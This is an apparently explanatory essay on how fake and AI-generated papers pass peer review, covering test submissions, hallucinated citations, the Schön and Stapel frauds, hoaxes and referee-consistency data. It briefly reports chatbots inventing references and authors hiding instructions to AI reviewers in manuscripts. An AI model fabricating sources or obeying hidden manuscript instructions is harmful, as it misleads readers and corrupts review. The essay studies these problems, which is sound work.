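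A plagiarism checker might have missed the copying because the author had rewritten the text. Looking up the references wouldn't have exposed the paper either, because nearly all of them were real, though most had nothing to do with the subject.

Ottoman specialists would almost certainly have known that there was no such election, so the paper was more likely to waste their time than to be published. A more careful forger could have attached the Russian numbers to a real election. To catch the forgery, the referees would then have needed to recognise the data or ask where it came from.

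### Two papers made to order

The journalist Benjamin Skuse tested a journal's checks more deliberately for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He arranged with *IEEE Access*, a journal from the same organisation, to submit two AI-made papers on optical solitons, pulses of light that keep their shape as they travel. *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026) summarises the test.

Skuse assembled the first paper from text that the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini wrote about a study nobody had done. One program flagged 12 of the paper's references as invented, and another could not verify 24. Skuse also showed the paper to Gaetano Assanto, a soliton researcher and former collaborator. Assanto thought it looked professional, but he found too many abbreviations in the abstract and doubted some of the physics. A referee might say much the same about a weak but genuine paper.

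For the second paper, Skuse used FARS, a system that plans a study, runs computer experiments and writes up the results. He deleted the statement disclosing its use and put his own name on the paper. The checking software found no invented references, but it missed the meaningless labels and other oddities that Jenny Mahoney, the journal's executive editor, saw in the figures. Mahoney also said the journal would have rejected the paper for relying so heavily on preprints, papers posted online before peer review.

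*IEEE Access* published neither paper, but this is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary submissions. Mahoney had agreed to the test in advance, so he had reason to look closely. Neither paper reached referees, so nobody knows what referees would have said.

Fluent, technical nonsense can get past referees. *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a blog post from Columbia University's mathematics department, discusses a published physics paper to which AI had contributed ideas. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim took a while to realise that the paper was nonsense, and expects more "papers that pass peer review because they look technically correct".

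### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references provide much better data than these single cases, because researchers can check whether millions of cited articles exist without judging the science. A language model asked for sources may make up a plausible article and credit it to real people. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Guillaume Cabanac, who had searched the literature for SCIgen papers, learned in 2026 that a dental journal had cited a paper under his name that he didn't recognise. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

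Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University searched 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the rate rose quickly. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes a similar search of 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. GPTZero, an AI-detection company, ran that search and found 100 invented references in 53 papers, though three to five experts had reviewed each one.

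| Accepted papers | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| Biomedical, 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| Biomedical, 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Biomedical, first seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1 in 91 |

Other conferences have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in more than 100 papers accepted for the main programme or the secondary "Findings" collection of EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026 at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, counting only those that people had checked and confirmed as invented.

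The biomedical rates in the table are probably far too low. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* explains that Topaz's group checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number of a record in the main index of medical articles. An invented article has no such number, so the search could catch only invented references that carried another paper's number.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked titles instead, comparing 111 million references with large databases and Google Scholar. They measured how far the share of untraceable titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT, and they attribute the excess to AI. For PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's group had searched, they estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as that group found in more than three years. Across all four archives they studied, they estimate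 about 147,000 for 2025. They can't identify individual fake references with this method, and they assume that ordinary citation mistakes stayed about as common as before.

Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references with their published journal versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. So editors, reviewers and authors together removed only about 15%, and the authors may have corrected some of those without being asked. Journals may have caught somewhat more than 15%, because the sample excludes any preprint that a journal rejected over its references.

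Reviewers probably miss made-up references because they don't look them up. The references look real on the page, since the format is usually correct and the authors are often real. One editor writes in Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* that reviewers are skilled at judging research quality, not at detecting AI fakes.

However, most papers with invented references are not wholly invented. Topaz's group found one with 18 fake references out of 30, but Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers with only a few. The share of arXiv papers with at least half their references untraceable rose by just 0.1 percentage points. Usually, a real researcher probably copied a chatbot's suggestions without checking them.

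Software could remove most of these errors before a referee sees them. The machine-learning conference ICLR has hired GPTZero to check its submissions, according to Fortune (2026). Citations to real articles that don't support the claim are harder to catch, and Zhao and colleagues think they are more common.

### Asking the authors

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, tried questioning authors instead of studying their texts. In August 2026 he chose ten submissions that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to talk about them. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one made an appointment but didn't turn up.

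According to 机器之心, Shah met the other seven papers' authors. Three, all sole authors, couldn't answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or where it supported the claims in its abstract. Two of them later emailed written answers, which Pangram rated as 100% AI. Another three could explain the general idea but struggled with the technical details.

Only one author answered every question, and Shah found a major error in one of that paper's main conclusions. The author then admitted the error. The interviews therefore tested whether authors understood their papers, and an editor still had to check whether the papers were correct.

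Shah chose papers that editors already thought were bad, so we can't estimate from three failures out of seven how common such authors are among all of TMLR's submissions. The method is also slow. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, or about three hours each, which is more than a BMJ referee spent on a full review. TMLR now rejects about 53% of its submissions without review, up from about 6% in 2023. It has also begun adding an AI review to each submission, although Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that some authors hide instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts.

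Shah and three colleagues have since developed an automated exam for authors. They tested it on 31 researchers, who each answered questions about a paper of their own and one they had never seen. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. But the exam would fail about one genuine author in five.

Some authors evidently don't read their papers before submitting them. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contain either an admission of made-up results or blanks where results should be. One describes all the values in its tables as "simulated placeholder results". Shah cautions that such statements don't establish whether AI wrote the papers or whether anyone meant to deceive.

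### An AI-written paper that reviewers liked

AI can also write papers about real experiments. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe The AI Scientist, which comes up with an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper. They sent three of its papers to a workshop at the ICLR 2025 conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 papers under review, but not which.

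One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 means "accept". The other two scored too low to be accepted. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the first paper, but the team withdrew it, having agreed beforehand to withdraw all three.

The reviewers made no obvious mistake in liking the paper, though people sometimes describe them as victims of a hoax. Lu and colleagues thought the paper was good enough for a workshop but not for the main conference. It reported a negative result, which suited a workshop on the limits of deep learning.

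The test was also not very hard for the AI. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, and if three papers each have a 70% chance, at least one will get in 97% of the time. But the system ran on models that are now well over a year old, so newer ones may do better.

People picked the most promising output at each stage but didn't edit the papers. Before submitting, they also checked that the code correctly implemented each paper's idea, which referees can't do if they receive only a manuscript.

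## Why did the data fabricated by Schön and Stapel pass peer review?

The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön and the social psychologist Diederik Stapel published invented results for years, often in the leading journals of their fields. Committees later examined their papers, the surviving data and their colleagues' accounts, so we know far more about these two frauds than about most. Schön's referees had few clues in any single manuscript, but many of Stapel's papers contained impossible or very unlikely numbers that a referee could have noticed without asking for any data.

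### Transistors nobody else could make

Schön worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes the field-effect transistor used in most of the disputed work. In this device, an insulating layer covers a thin crystal, and an electrode called the gate sits on the insulator. A voltage on the gate repels charges of the same sign, leaving an excess of the opposite charge at the crystal's surface, where a current can then flow. With a high enough voltage, a researcher can change how the material conducts without adding chemicals.

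Schön and his colleagues reported that this method turned organic crystals such as pentacene into superconductors, which carry current without resistance. They also reported the first plastic superconductor, an organic laser and a transistor made from a single molecule. Some scientists thought a Nobel Prize was certain, according to Times Higher Education. *Science* eventually retracted eight of Schön's papers and *Nature* seven.

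Other laboratories tried to reproduce Schön's results and couldn't. This made physicists uneasy but did not expose the fraud, because anyone who failed could assume that their own materials weren't good enough. The experiments needed very pure crystals and an insulating layer that could withstand unusually high voltages, and Schön made the layers on a machine at his old university in Konstanz, Germany.

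### The same noise in different graphs

The first strong evidence against Schön came from comparing his papers. Researchers at Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, that a graph in one of his *Nature* papers closely resembled one in *Science*. The two papers described transistors made from slightly different materials. Real measurements contain noise, small random variations that differ even when you measure the same device twice. But the noise at both ends of the curves in these two graphs matches down to each wiggle.

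Schön said he had mixed up the figures, and he published a corrected one. The excuse was believable for a single pair of graphs, but Paul McEuen of Cornell then found some of the same noise in a third graph, from an earlier *Science* paper about pentacene. McEuen and Sohn found two more sets of matching curves, and soon six papers in three journals were under suspicion.

Referees had little chance of noticing this. The first two papers came out in 2001, so their referees may have read them at about the same time. The pentacene paper was already in print, but a referee would have needed a reason to compare the noise in graphs of different materials.

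### What the Bell Labs committee found

Bell Labs appointed a committee under Malcolm Beasley, a Stanford physicist, to investigate. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) examined 24 allegations and concluded that Schön had committed misconduct in 16. Another six were troubling but lacked compelling evidence, and two had no clear connection to a publication. Bell Labs fired Schön the day the report came out, according to *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct* (Durrani, 2002).

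Some of the evidence was within a single paper, in a figure showing four curves of electrical resistance for polythiophene, a plastic. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) explains that one curve was another multiplied by 3.96, except at one point. The committee confirmed this with the plotting data from an early draft, which referees would not normally receive. A referee might have noticed that the two curves had the same shape, but that isn't very surprising for one material at two voltages.

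A specialist had more to question in a paper on carbon-60, a ball-shaped molecule. The carbon-60's resistance dropped much more sharply than the committee expected in such a thin conducting layer. A referee could have asked about this without suspecting fraud. But the curve was one of 20 in the original figure, and the committee enlarged it to show the problem. Most of its points came from a formula, and Schön told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better."

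The committee also questioned an unpublished manuscript on how to make the insulating layers. Its results were so precise that Schön would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get them. Laboratories trying to copy the technique had studied the manuscript intensely.

Raw data might have settled the matter much earlier. By the time the committee asked for the files, Schön had deleted nearly all of them, reportedly because his old computer lacked memory. None of the working devices survived, and no colleague had witnessed any of the most important results, so the committee couldn't determine whether any of the claimed effects were real.

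Beasley and colleagues cleared all of Schön's co-authors of misconduct, but found it much harder to decide whether they should have checked the work more carefully, because physicists had no agreed standard for this. They concluded that most had met their responsibilities, but left open the case of Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author. Batlogg had acted properly once people raised specific concerns, but such extraordinary claims may have called for stricter checks beforehand. Batlogg later said he had asked Schön for more data and experimental details, and that this had not been enough. Referees were in a much weaker position to check the work, because they had only the manuscript and no authority over Schön.

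### Experiments at schools that never took part

Stapel worked at the universities of Amsterdam, Groningen and Tilburg, and became a dean at Tilburg in 2010. Each university appointed a committee to investigate him. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees' *Falende wetenschap* (2012), published in English as *Flawed Science*, describes how he usually worked.

Stapel and a student or colleague would develop a theory and design an experiment in detail. The partner prepared the questionnaires and other materials, such as chocolate bars for the participants, and often drew up a table of the results they expected. Stapel said he would run the experiment at schools where he had contacts. Instead he threw the materials away and made up the answers at his computer, working from a blank questionnaire. A few weeks later his partner received a complete data file, or tables of results, and could start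 writing the paper.

In other cases someone collected real data, but Stapel changed it before the student saw it. He did this at least once in response to comments from a journal. He took the data back for further analysis and added about ten observations, after which the results confirmed every hypothesis. Referees who ask for stronger evidence may therefore lead a fraud to fabricate more convincing data.

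The committees examined 137 publications and established fraud in 55, according to Levelt (2013), a letter from the three chairs. They found strong signs of fraud in ten more. (The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) gives 11, but the committees' report lists ten.) Ten doctoral dissertations also contained invented data. The committees found no evidence that any student or co-author had knowingly helped.

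Three young researchers in Stapel's department exposed him. They watched him for months until they had enough details to show that something was wrong, then told the head of department in late August 2011. Three other young researchers had raised the alarm earlier, and two professors had noticed data that looked too good to be true, but nothing came of it.

Stapel's colleague Ad Vingerhoets asked him whether boys and girls had answered differently in a study. Stapel replied that nobody had entered the data into a computer yet, although he had already shown Vingerhoets averages and other statistics that seemed to require a computer. Scientific American's *Failing the scientists-in-training* reports that Vingerhoets suspected fraud and consulted a retired professor, who asked whether he really believed someone of Stapel's status would fake data. Vingerhoets decided not to report his suspicion.

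Failed replications exposed neither Schön nor Stapel. Researchers who couldn't repeat Stapel's experiments assumed they lacked his skill, and colleagues who called his data "too good to be true" meant it as a compliment, according to Times Higher Education's *Black hole at heart of star's collapse*. The few systematic attempts that failed never became widely known because journals wouldn't publish them.

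### Numbers that could not be right

Unlike most of the evidence against Schön, much of the evidence the committees found against Stapel was in the text and tables of individual papers. The table gives some examples. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and psychologists usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. The t and F statistics compare differences between groups with the variation within them.

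| What a paper reported | Why a referee could have questioned it |
|---|---|
| Several t values such as 0.90, with p below 0.05 | A t of 0.90 means a p-value of at least 0.37 |
| Averages from repeated experiments that matched to four decimal places | Different groups of people give slightly different averages |
| 24 tests for a difference between groups, all with F below 1 | Even without any real difference, some should be above 1 by chance |
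| Experimental conditions that explained 85% or even 95% of the variation in people's answers | The average in two leading journals was 22% |
| A standard deviation so large that everyone must have chosen one end of the scale or the other | Some people normally choose an answer in between |

A reader could spot the problem in the first row with a basic knowledge of statistics, without suspecting fraud. The committees treated it as incompetence, not as evidence of invented data, and one co-author was surprised to hear that it made no sense.

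Checking the 24 tests takes a short calculation. If there is no real difference between two large groups, F falls below 1 about 68% of the time. The chance of this happening in all 24 independent tests is 0.68^24, or about one in 10,000. The last row is also easy to check. For instance, on a scale from 1 to 7 with an average of 4, the standard deviation can only be 3 if half the people answered 1 and half answered 7.

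Some problems were visible only across many papers. Stapel's experiments almost always confirmed his hypotheses, but a referee with a single manuscript saw only one success, which was no reason to object. Even if all his theories were true and each experiment had an 80% chance of confirming them, he would have had only about a 1% chance of 20 successes in a row.

The data files also contained signs of fabrication. When the statisticians sorted participants by their answers instead of by number, they could see that Stapel had copied blocks of scores from one experiment to another. Some files had no missing answers, although people filling in a paper questionnaire nearly always skip a few questions.

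Stapel also had trouble making more than two variables fit together. If a threatening situation makes people more cautious because it frightens them, it should make little difference to caution among people who are equally frightened. In some of Stapel's data, this kind of effect remained just as large, because he had made up the relationship between each pair of variables separately.

The committees investigating Stapel had no data or other research materials for 32 publications from Amsterdam and 17 from Groningen, so their statisticians worked mainly from the published text. They found strong signs of fraud in ten of the 49, or about 20%. This gives only a rough idea of how often the text alone revealed fraud, because nobody knows how many of the 49 contained invented data, and Stapel says he did not commit fraud in Amsterdam. The statisticians were also looking for fraud and had much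 more time than a referee does.

### Trusting authors and checking their arithmetic

After the Schön report, Donald Levy, editor of the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, told Physics Today that the referees could not have been expected to catch the misconduct. He said referees have to assume that authors act in good faith, because it is nearly impossible to evaluate a paper once you allow for fraud. Marc Brodsky, head of the American Institute of Physics, added that a referee's main job is to check that the results are physically reasonable and that the paper has enough detail for others to question them.

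This is a good defence of Schön's referees, who could not have known that he had reused a curve from an unpublished manuscript or replaced measurements with a formula. Even by Brodsky's standard, though, the referees of the carbon-60 paper might have asked about the sharp drop in resistance.

The defence is weaker for Stapel's referees. The committee chairs wrote that reviewers and colleagues had noticed "virtually nothing of all the impossibilities, peculiarities and sloppiness" in his work. *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, an opinion piece in the Tilburg University publication Univers, counters that the committees already knew most of the research was fraudulent, while the reviewers were judging a star scientist with a spotless reputation.

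A very large effect may look suspicious only in hindsight, which can explain why reviewers did not suspect fraud. But a t of 0.90 cannot have a p-value below 0.05, however honest the author is. Good faith requires a referee to believe that the author ran the experiment, but not to accept impossible statistics. Reviewers had also let impossible numbers through in the heart failure report that Cole and colleagues used.

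The chairs' claim that reviewers noticed virtually nothing may still be too strong. The committees list papers, data, research materials and interviews among their sources, but not the journals' files of reviews. Some reviewers may have objected and been overruled, or persuaded a journal to reject a paper that Stapel then published elsewhere.

The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees also accuse journals of encouraging bad practice. Co-authors told the committees that editors and reviewers had asked them to remove variables that spoiled the argument, or experimental conditions that had shown no effect. Some reviewers asked for pilot studies after the main experiment was finished, and the authors then wrote these up as if they had come first. Stapel made a similar complaint in a 2013 interview with the journalist Yudhijit Bhattacharjee, which the teaching page *Fraud & misconduct* quotes. He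 said editors were telling authors, "Leave out this stuff. Make it simpler."

Stapel and his co-authors had an obvious motive to blame the journals, but several people described similar requests from reviewers to remove awkward results. If they are right, reviewers were making fraud harder to spot. Real experiments usually produce some awkward results, so a perfectly tidy paper should be a warning sign, but it no longer is if reviewers routinely ask honest authors to leave them out.

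### Checks on data today

Both scandals led to new rules. Bell Labs began requiring researchers to archive their computer files and post manuscripts internally for comment before publication. The University of Groningen introduced a pledge of integrity and gave every doctoral student two supervisors. Nobody knows how much fraud there is, so it is hard to tell whether such rules reduce it. In 2002 Martin Blume, editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, said the *Physical Review* received 6 to 12 accusations of misconduct a year but almost never heard of fabricated data, "although we don't know what's not being caught".

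Many journals in Stapel's time already made authors promise to share their data, but the committees found that authors often broke this promise and journals did not check. Asking for the data before publication seems to work much better. At *Anaesthesia*, Carlisle found false data far more often in trials that came with each patient's values than in those that didn't.

Simple automated checks can also find problems in data that researchers have used for years. In *Non-unique Records in International Survey Projects*, Slomczynski, Powałko and Krauze (2017) searched 1,721 national surveys with 2.3 million respondents for people whose answers all matched someone else's. They found duplicates in 17 of the 22 international projects. Duplicates may come from clerical mistakes or from interviewers who invent respondents, so someone still has to investigate each case.

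Other checks need only the published results. Free software such as statcheck recalculates p-values from the reported statistics, so it would flag the t values of 0.90 in seconds. Investigators can sometimes go further without seeing the raw data. Retraction Watch's *Förster report cites “unavoidable” conclusion of data manipulation* (2014) describes a complaint about a paper by the social psychologist Jens Förster. The complainant had asked for the raw data without success, but obtained standard deviations and group sizes by email. The Dutch national board for research integrity concluded that somebody must have manipulated the results. Förster denied doing so.

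These methods work best on careless frauds. Stapel filled in his data files by hand, and the committees point out that more advanced statistical methods of inventing data would not leave the same traces. A fraud could use a computer to generate modest effects, realistic noise and a few missing answers. That data might pass all of these checks, and a journal would have to contact the schools to learn that the experiment never happened.

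## What does a successful hoax show about how reliable reviewers are?

Sokal himself soon decided that his hoax proved very little. In 1996 he announced that "some fashionable sectors of the American academic Left have been getting intellectually lazy". Two years later, in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove* (Sokal, 1998), he wrote that "not much can be deduced" from a journal's having printed his parody. It didn't prove that cultural studies is nonsense, or that standards in the field are generally low. He thought it showed only that the editors of one "rather marginal journal" had neglected their duty. They had printed an article about quantum physics that they couldn't understand, and had not asked anyone who knew the subject. The sociologist al-Gharbi (2018) quotes both passages in an essay on the grievance-studies hoax.

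The statistics support Sokal's later, more cautious view of his hoax. He sent one paper to one journal, *Social Text*, which accepted it, so the 95% confidence interval for how often the journal would accept such a paper runs from 2.5% to 100%.

### Tries that nobody hears about

If every journal in a field rejects nine fakes out of ten, a hoaxer who sends a fake to ten of them has a 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% chance that at least one will accept it. With 20 journals the chance is 88%, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

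How much a successful hoax shows about reviewers depends on how many journals the hoaxer was willing to try. Suppose we don't know whether a field's journals accept 10% of fake papers or 50%. If a hoaxer tries one journal and gets in, that result is five times as likely at the 50% rate as at the 10% rate. But if the hoaxer was willing to try ten journals and tells us only that one of them accepted the paper, the chance of success was 65% at the lower rate and 99.9% at the higher one. The success is then only about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate.

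The same thing happens when many people try once each. If 50 hoaxers each send a fake to one of the careful journals, about five will succeed, and newspapers won't report the 45 rejections. Al-Gharbi mentions two philosophers who got a deliberately nonsensical article into the *Journal of Badiou Studies*, and hoaxers who published a fake study tracing the Berlin Wall's guard dogs back to dogs from Nazi concentration camps. Nobody knows how many similar papers editors rejected.

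The grievance-studies hoaxers were more open about their failures than most. They say in Areo that they had committed to reporting their results whether they succeeded or failed, and they listed all 20 papers. We can therefore work out a success rate, although it depends heavily on what we count as an attempt.

### Seven out of how many?

Journals accepted seven of the hoaxers' papers. BuzzFeed News' *These Hoaxers Tricked Gender Journals Into Publishing Fake Studies* reports that other journals had first rejected two of them, so the other five were accepted by the first journal that saw them. According to al-Gharbi, Lindsay later said on Twitter that the team had made 48 submissions to 29 journals.

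| What counts as a try | Tries | Acceptances | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each paper | 20 | 7 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| Each paper with a settled outcome | 13 | 7 | 54% | 29% to 77% |
| Each paper that reached referees | 16 | 7 | 44% | 23% to 67% |
| Each paper's first submission | 20 | 5 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| Every submission | 48 | 7 | 15% | 7% to 27% |

The 54% leaves out papers that ran out of time, which makes it look like the fairest figure, but it partly depends on how persistent the hoaxers were. An acceptance settles a paper's fate, but hoaxers can always send a rejected paper to another journal. The six failures in that row are therefore papers they chose to give up on.

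The last row is the best guide to how well a typical journal in the project kept the papers out. The rate per paper shows how often a determined author eventually gets published, and it rises with every new submission. If each submission really had a 15% chance, an author willing to make ten would get published about 80% of the time.

Al-Gharbi puts the success rate per submission at 23%, a figure that also counts as successes four papers that journals had asked the hoaxers to revise and resubmit. Even on this count, the journals turned away more than three-quarters of the submissions. Al-Gharbi concludes that this contradicts the hoaxers' claim that "just about anything can be made to work" if it has the right politics and cites the right literature.

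The intervals in the table are also too narrow, since they treat the tries as independent and the papers as interchangeable. The early papers were much cruder than the later ones. Al-Gharbi reports that papers with invented data were more than twice as likely to be accepted as those without, and *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* (2020) reports that journals with higher impact factors (whose articles other researchers cite more often) were more likely to reject the hoaxes. BuzzFeed News found that four of the seven journals that accepted a paper ranked 5th, 8th, 24th and 27th among 42 women's studies journals, and the other three weren't in the ranking. A team that used more invented data and submitted to lower-impact journals could have got a much higher acceptance rate in the same field.

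### Compared with what?

Sarah Richardson, a Harvard historian of science who also works on gender and sexuality, told BuzzFeed News that the experiment had no control, so it supports no conclusion by the hoaxers' own scientific standards.

The hoax results don't show how well reviewers can tell hoaxes from real work unless we also know how often the same 29 journals accept ordinary papers. If they accept 15% of genuine submissions, their reviewers couldn't tell the difference. If they accept 60%, the reviewers were rejecting hoaxes far more often than real papers.

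Al-Gharbi points out that social scientists had been sending journals deceptive papers since at least 1975, and that most of these studies included a control group. A suitable control for this hoax would have been sincere papers that used the same theories and real data. Al-Gharbi expects these would have done better than the hoaxes, because the hoaxers had more success as their papers improved.

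The hoaxers make one comparison with ordinary papers. They say that 80% of their papers went to full peer review, and that this is in line with major journals in these fields, which usually reject 10% to 20% of papers without it. But the 80% is a share of papers, not submissions, so a paper that one editor rejected immediately and another sent to referees would count as reviewed.

The project's results also differed by field. The sociologist Gabriel Rossman counted six rejections in six tries at sociology journals, whereas gender and cultural studies journals accepted or asked for revisions to 11 of 15 papers. If the field made no difference, all six sociology papers would fail only about once in 260 times. BuzzFeed News counts only three submissions to sociology journals, all of which failed. Sociology journals may be stricter, or the hoaxers may have been worse at imitating sociology. Al-Gharbi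 thinks the second explanation is plausible, since none of the three hoaxers had much background in sociology and its journals strongly prefer quantitative work.

Pluckrose replied to critics that the hoaxers "don't claim" the problems they studied are worse than others in academic publishing. That would make a control group less important, but it is hard to reconcile with their essay in Areo, which calls peer review inadequate in grievance studies and adds that "in most fields it works extremely well". The essay is comparing grievance studies with other fields, and the project collected no data on those fields.

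Even without a control group for comparison, the hoaxers can argue that the papers were so bad that no competent referee should have accepted even one. That argument requires agreement that the papers were bad, and Cole's reading of them shows how hard that is to get. Liam Kofi Bright, a philosopher who has studied scientific fraud, objected in comments to BuzzFeed News that conclusions that seem absurd may turn out to be true, noting that some philosophers doubt whether tables exist.

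The hoaxers later weakened this argument. In *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated* (2021), their reply to Cole, they agree that the project should not be understood as a hoax and that *Fat Studies* should reinstate the retracted bodybuilding paper. They may mean only that the paper is no worse than others in the journal. But if it belongs there, the referees who accepted it didn't make an obvious mistake.

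### How much referees disagree about genuine papers

In 1982, Peters and Ceci resubmitted genuine articles to the psychology journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. The experiment had no control group, but it shows how journals judged the same paper a second time. The journals, which normally rejected 80% of submissions, rejected eight of the nine articles they didn't recognise. Of the 18 referees who reviewed those nine, 16 recommended rejection, often because of "serious methodological flaws".

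The journals rejected these papers at close to their usual rate, though the result looks shocking. If each of the nine papers had the usual 80% chance of rejection, there was a 44% chance that at least eight would be rejected. So we would expect a result like this if a paper's earlier acceptance had no bearing on its chances the second time.

The NeurIPS conference ran a larger and cleaner test in 2014 and again in 2021. Its organisers picked about 10% of submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. In 2021 the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same submission. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second experiment and compares it with the first.

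| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The third row gives the benchmark, which is how often two committees would disagree if they chose papers at random. In 2021 the committees accepted an average of 22.7% of the papers, so random choices at that rate would differ on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them. The real committees disagreed less often, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process with different people.

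A simulation in Huang's *The Review Lottery* (2026) suggests that such disagreement is still normal. Huang used the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2017 and 2025, and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers. Huang found no robust sign that decisions had become more or less consistent over that period. The method somewhat overestimated consistency when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, so the true rate of disagreement may be higher.

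Most of this disagreement isn't about missed errors. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisit the experiment they ran as the conference's chairs in 2014. They estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for each reviewer's harshness, came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior committee members about the split decisions of 2021, and in 48% of the answers, the members said the paper was borderline.

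Sometimes, though, one committee found a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other missed. When only one committee wanted a paper, the 2021 organisers accepted it unless they judged that it had a fatal flaw. They rejected four of the 203 disputed papers for that reason. Those four probably don't include every serious error that only one committee noticed, because some were fixable. Both committees may also have missed other errors.

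Cortes and Lawrence also warn that consistent decisions needn't be right. Two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly. As a separate check, they looked up how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Among accepted papers, review scores had no significant relationship with citations. Among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

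When one NeurIPS committee rejected a paper in 2021, the other had a 15% chance of accepting it. Journals accepted the same share of the hoaxers' submissions. The fields are too different for the match to mean much, and many rejected NeurIPS papers are decent work. More than a third of those rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues. But a journal's referees don't have to be unusually careless or biased to accept one in seven of the papers that another panel would reject.

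But Peters and Ceci's result looks extreme by the standard of NeurIPS. If each of their nine papers had a 50% chance of rejection, at least eight would be rejected only 2% of the time. Reviewing at psychology journals may have been much noisier in 1982, or the referees may have been biased against unknown institutions, as Peters and Ceci thought. They didn't resubmit any papers under the original names, so we can't separate these explanations.

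### How many published papers are fake?

Even if reviewers often pass fakes, journals may contain few of them, because the number published also depends on the base rate, which is how common fakes are among all submissions.

Suppose a field's journals receive 100,000 papers, of which 100 are fake. The journals accept 30% of the fakes and 25% of the real papers, so they publish 30 fakes and 24,975 real papers. About 0.12% of what they publish is fake.

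The reviewers in this example accept fake papers more often than real ones, so they do worse than chance at spotting fakes. Nearly everything in the journals is still genuine because nearly every author was honest. The next table changes the base rate and keeps the acceptance rate for real papers at 25%.

| Fakes among submissions | Fakes among published papers, if 30% of fakes pass | If every fake passes |
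|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 14% | 16% | 39% |

The last row is plausible, since Carlisle found false data in about 14% of the trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*, although that includes honest miscalculations. Moving down the table changes the result far more than moving across it. Even a complete failure to catch fakes barely affects the average published paper when fakes are rare, but it leaves readers with a serious problem when they are common.

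SCIgen papers may be rare in print because hardly anyone submits them, rather than because reviewers catch them. To estimate what share of fakes reviewers catch, we would need to know how many they see, and hoaxers and frauds have no reason to keep a shared record of their submissions.

### The average case and the worst case

If we agree that a hoax paper was worthless, its acceptance proves that the journal accepted at least one paper it should have rejected. This is weak evidence about how reviewers do on average, but much stronger evidence about how they do in the worst case.

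Suppose a journal's reviewers would reject 990 of 1,000 possible fakes. They would catch 99% of fakes picked at random, but an author who knows which ten get through will succeed every time.

One successful hoax shows that a fake paper can get past the reviewers. No realistic number of rejections could rule that out. If reviewers caught all of 300 randomly chosen fakes, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of fakes would pass, but some still might.

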